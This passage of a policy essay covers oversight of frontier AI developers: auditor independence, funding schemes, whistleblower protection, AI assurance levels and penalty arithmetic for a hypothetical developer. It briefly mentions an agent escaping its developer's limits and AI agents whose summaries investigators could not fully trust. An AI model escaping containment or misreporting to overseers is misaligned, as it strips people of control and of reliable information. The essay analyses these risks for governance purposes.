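In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is already too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR staff could not meet the independence standards for accountants, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

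The last objection is the most serious because evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason to go easy on it, even if the developer doesn't pay them. A bank, by contrast, can't turn its examiners away. Friendly evaluators can still report bad news, as METR did in its November review.

Removing payment would therefore not be enough on its own. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI selected Transluce, approves its staff and decides on each request for more access. One useful safeguard is that Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

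The Gujarat reform suggests a stronger arrangement. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign each one an evaluator, pay the evaluator a flat fee and have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose several parts of this, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between jobs at auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. They think other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

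Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can do the work, and one that moved between rival firms would know the secrets of each. A shortage of money may be a smaller obstacle than a shortage of skilled staff, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### Employees who speak to evaluators

The engineers who ran Merrow's test are the people most likely to know that the company repeated it until the model passed. Whistleblower protection would let them tell an evaluator or a regulator without losing their jobs. Their reports can expose what the logs leave out. The protection also makes hiding a result riskier, because everyone involved has to stay silent.

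A dispute at OpenAI shows why engineers might hesitate to disclose information to auditors. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company cited the way he had communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no details. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns.

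Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The effect on candour may be much the same either way, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator. A better rule would list in advance what staff may share with a named evaluator without permission. It would protect employees from vague accusations of leaking, and the company from staff who pass on trade secrets unrelated to safety. Reuters reports that METR has proposed private staff interviews, which would also help.

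Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI did. But it is nearly true of incidents with no outside victim, which is where disclosures by employees matter most. Even there, protecting employees who speak up only helps so much, because a company can easily guess who spoke if only four people saw the test, and some engineers will keep quiet because they own shares in the company.

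### How much confidence an audit can give

The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* are part of a larger plan by 48 researchers. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in a market for audits. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices, based on secure access to non-public information. The researchers would audit the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside uses it.

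The plan grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. At lower AI Assurance Levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

| Level | What it involves | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
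| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper checks of systems and processes, not yet feasible | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company, not yet feasible | Research and early pilots |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance, which could include model internals, training processes, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material on site to only part of the audit team, or have an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share. Auditors would not be able to fully trust those summaries, just as the Hugging Face investigators could not fully trust what their AI agents told them.

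By this scale, the audits available to developers today cannot rule out deliberate deception. An AAL-2 audit of Merrow might well catch a badly designed test or an overconfident summary, but if managers had deleted the first result and told four engineers to say nothing, it might find no trace. Until the higher levels become feasible, catching deliberate fraud will depend heavily on whistleblowers and on evaluators who test the model themselves.

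Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If Merrow trained its model further in the week before launch, a clean audit of the earlier version would no longer count. They propose combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after incidents or releases.

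### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

US agencies grade thousands of banks, so researchers can compare similar ones under different examiners. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so nobody will be able to run an experiment like Gujarat's, and one unusual company could dominate any average. Evidence on which audit design works will have to come mostly from inside each company, for example from rechecking a random sample of tests and counting how often the results differ. But with so few firms, a regulator could keep evaluators in all of them.

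Measures of AI risk are also less settled than measures of bad loans. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, which shows whose estimate was closer. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed came with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, so honest people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. A regulator should therefore penalise Merrow for withholding a test result, which is a matter of fact, but be slower to penalise it for a judgement about the threshold that later looks wrong.

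Models also change much faster than loan books. Examiners who visit a bank every 12 months can catch most bad loans while the bank still holds them, but a developer may have replaced a model before a yearly audit of it is finished.

The most important difference is that some AI harms are irreversible. If examiners discover Tarrow's missing $12 million a year late, the bank can still correct its accounts and raise more capital. If Merrow publishes its model for anyone to download, or thieves copy it, nobody can take it back. The reporting inequality gives early and late discoveries equal weight. Suppose the evaluators' 70% chance of finding the problem consists of a 30% chance before launch and a 40% chance afterwards. The combined 70% might be enough to make Merrow report. But if Merrow hid the result anyway, a discovery after launch could lead to a penalty without undoing the harm.

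### Findings that need firm action whoever reports them

The two-week delay that Merrow earned by reporting makes sense only if two weeks are enough to make the model safe. Some findings call for firm action even if the developer reports them at once:

- a model can give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this;
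- an agent has escaped the limits its developer set and may still be active;
- someone has stolen a dangerous model, or could easily do so;
- the developer has falsified results, deleted logs or punished staff for reporting a problem.

The first finding should stop a launch until the safeguards work. The second and third require the developer to contain the danger and warn anyone at risk. In the fourth case, the regulator can no longer rely on the developer's other reports, so someone else has to repeat the developer's important tests. A company that confesses to falsifying results might deserve a smaller fine than one that is caught, but it should face just as much retesting.

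The regulator can still give generous credit for lesser problems, such as a late test or a weakness that Merrow can fix before launch. For serious ones, it can reduce the punishment but has to keep the measures that protect people. Suppose Merrow needs eight weeks to build and check its new safeguards. The regulator can waive the other four weeks of the 12-week stop, which reflect distrust of the company, so reporting costs 10 + 40 = $50 million. Without evaluators, hiding the problem costs $22 million, so this credit would not persuade Merrow to report.

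With evaluators present, hiding a result would cost Merrow $77 million, so it would report any result it had. But skipping the test would still cost slightly less than reporting, at $49 million. A $40 million fine for skipping a required test raises that to $89 million, which makes reporting the cheapest choice even with the launch eight weeks late.
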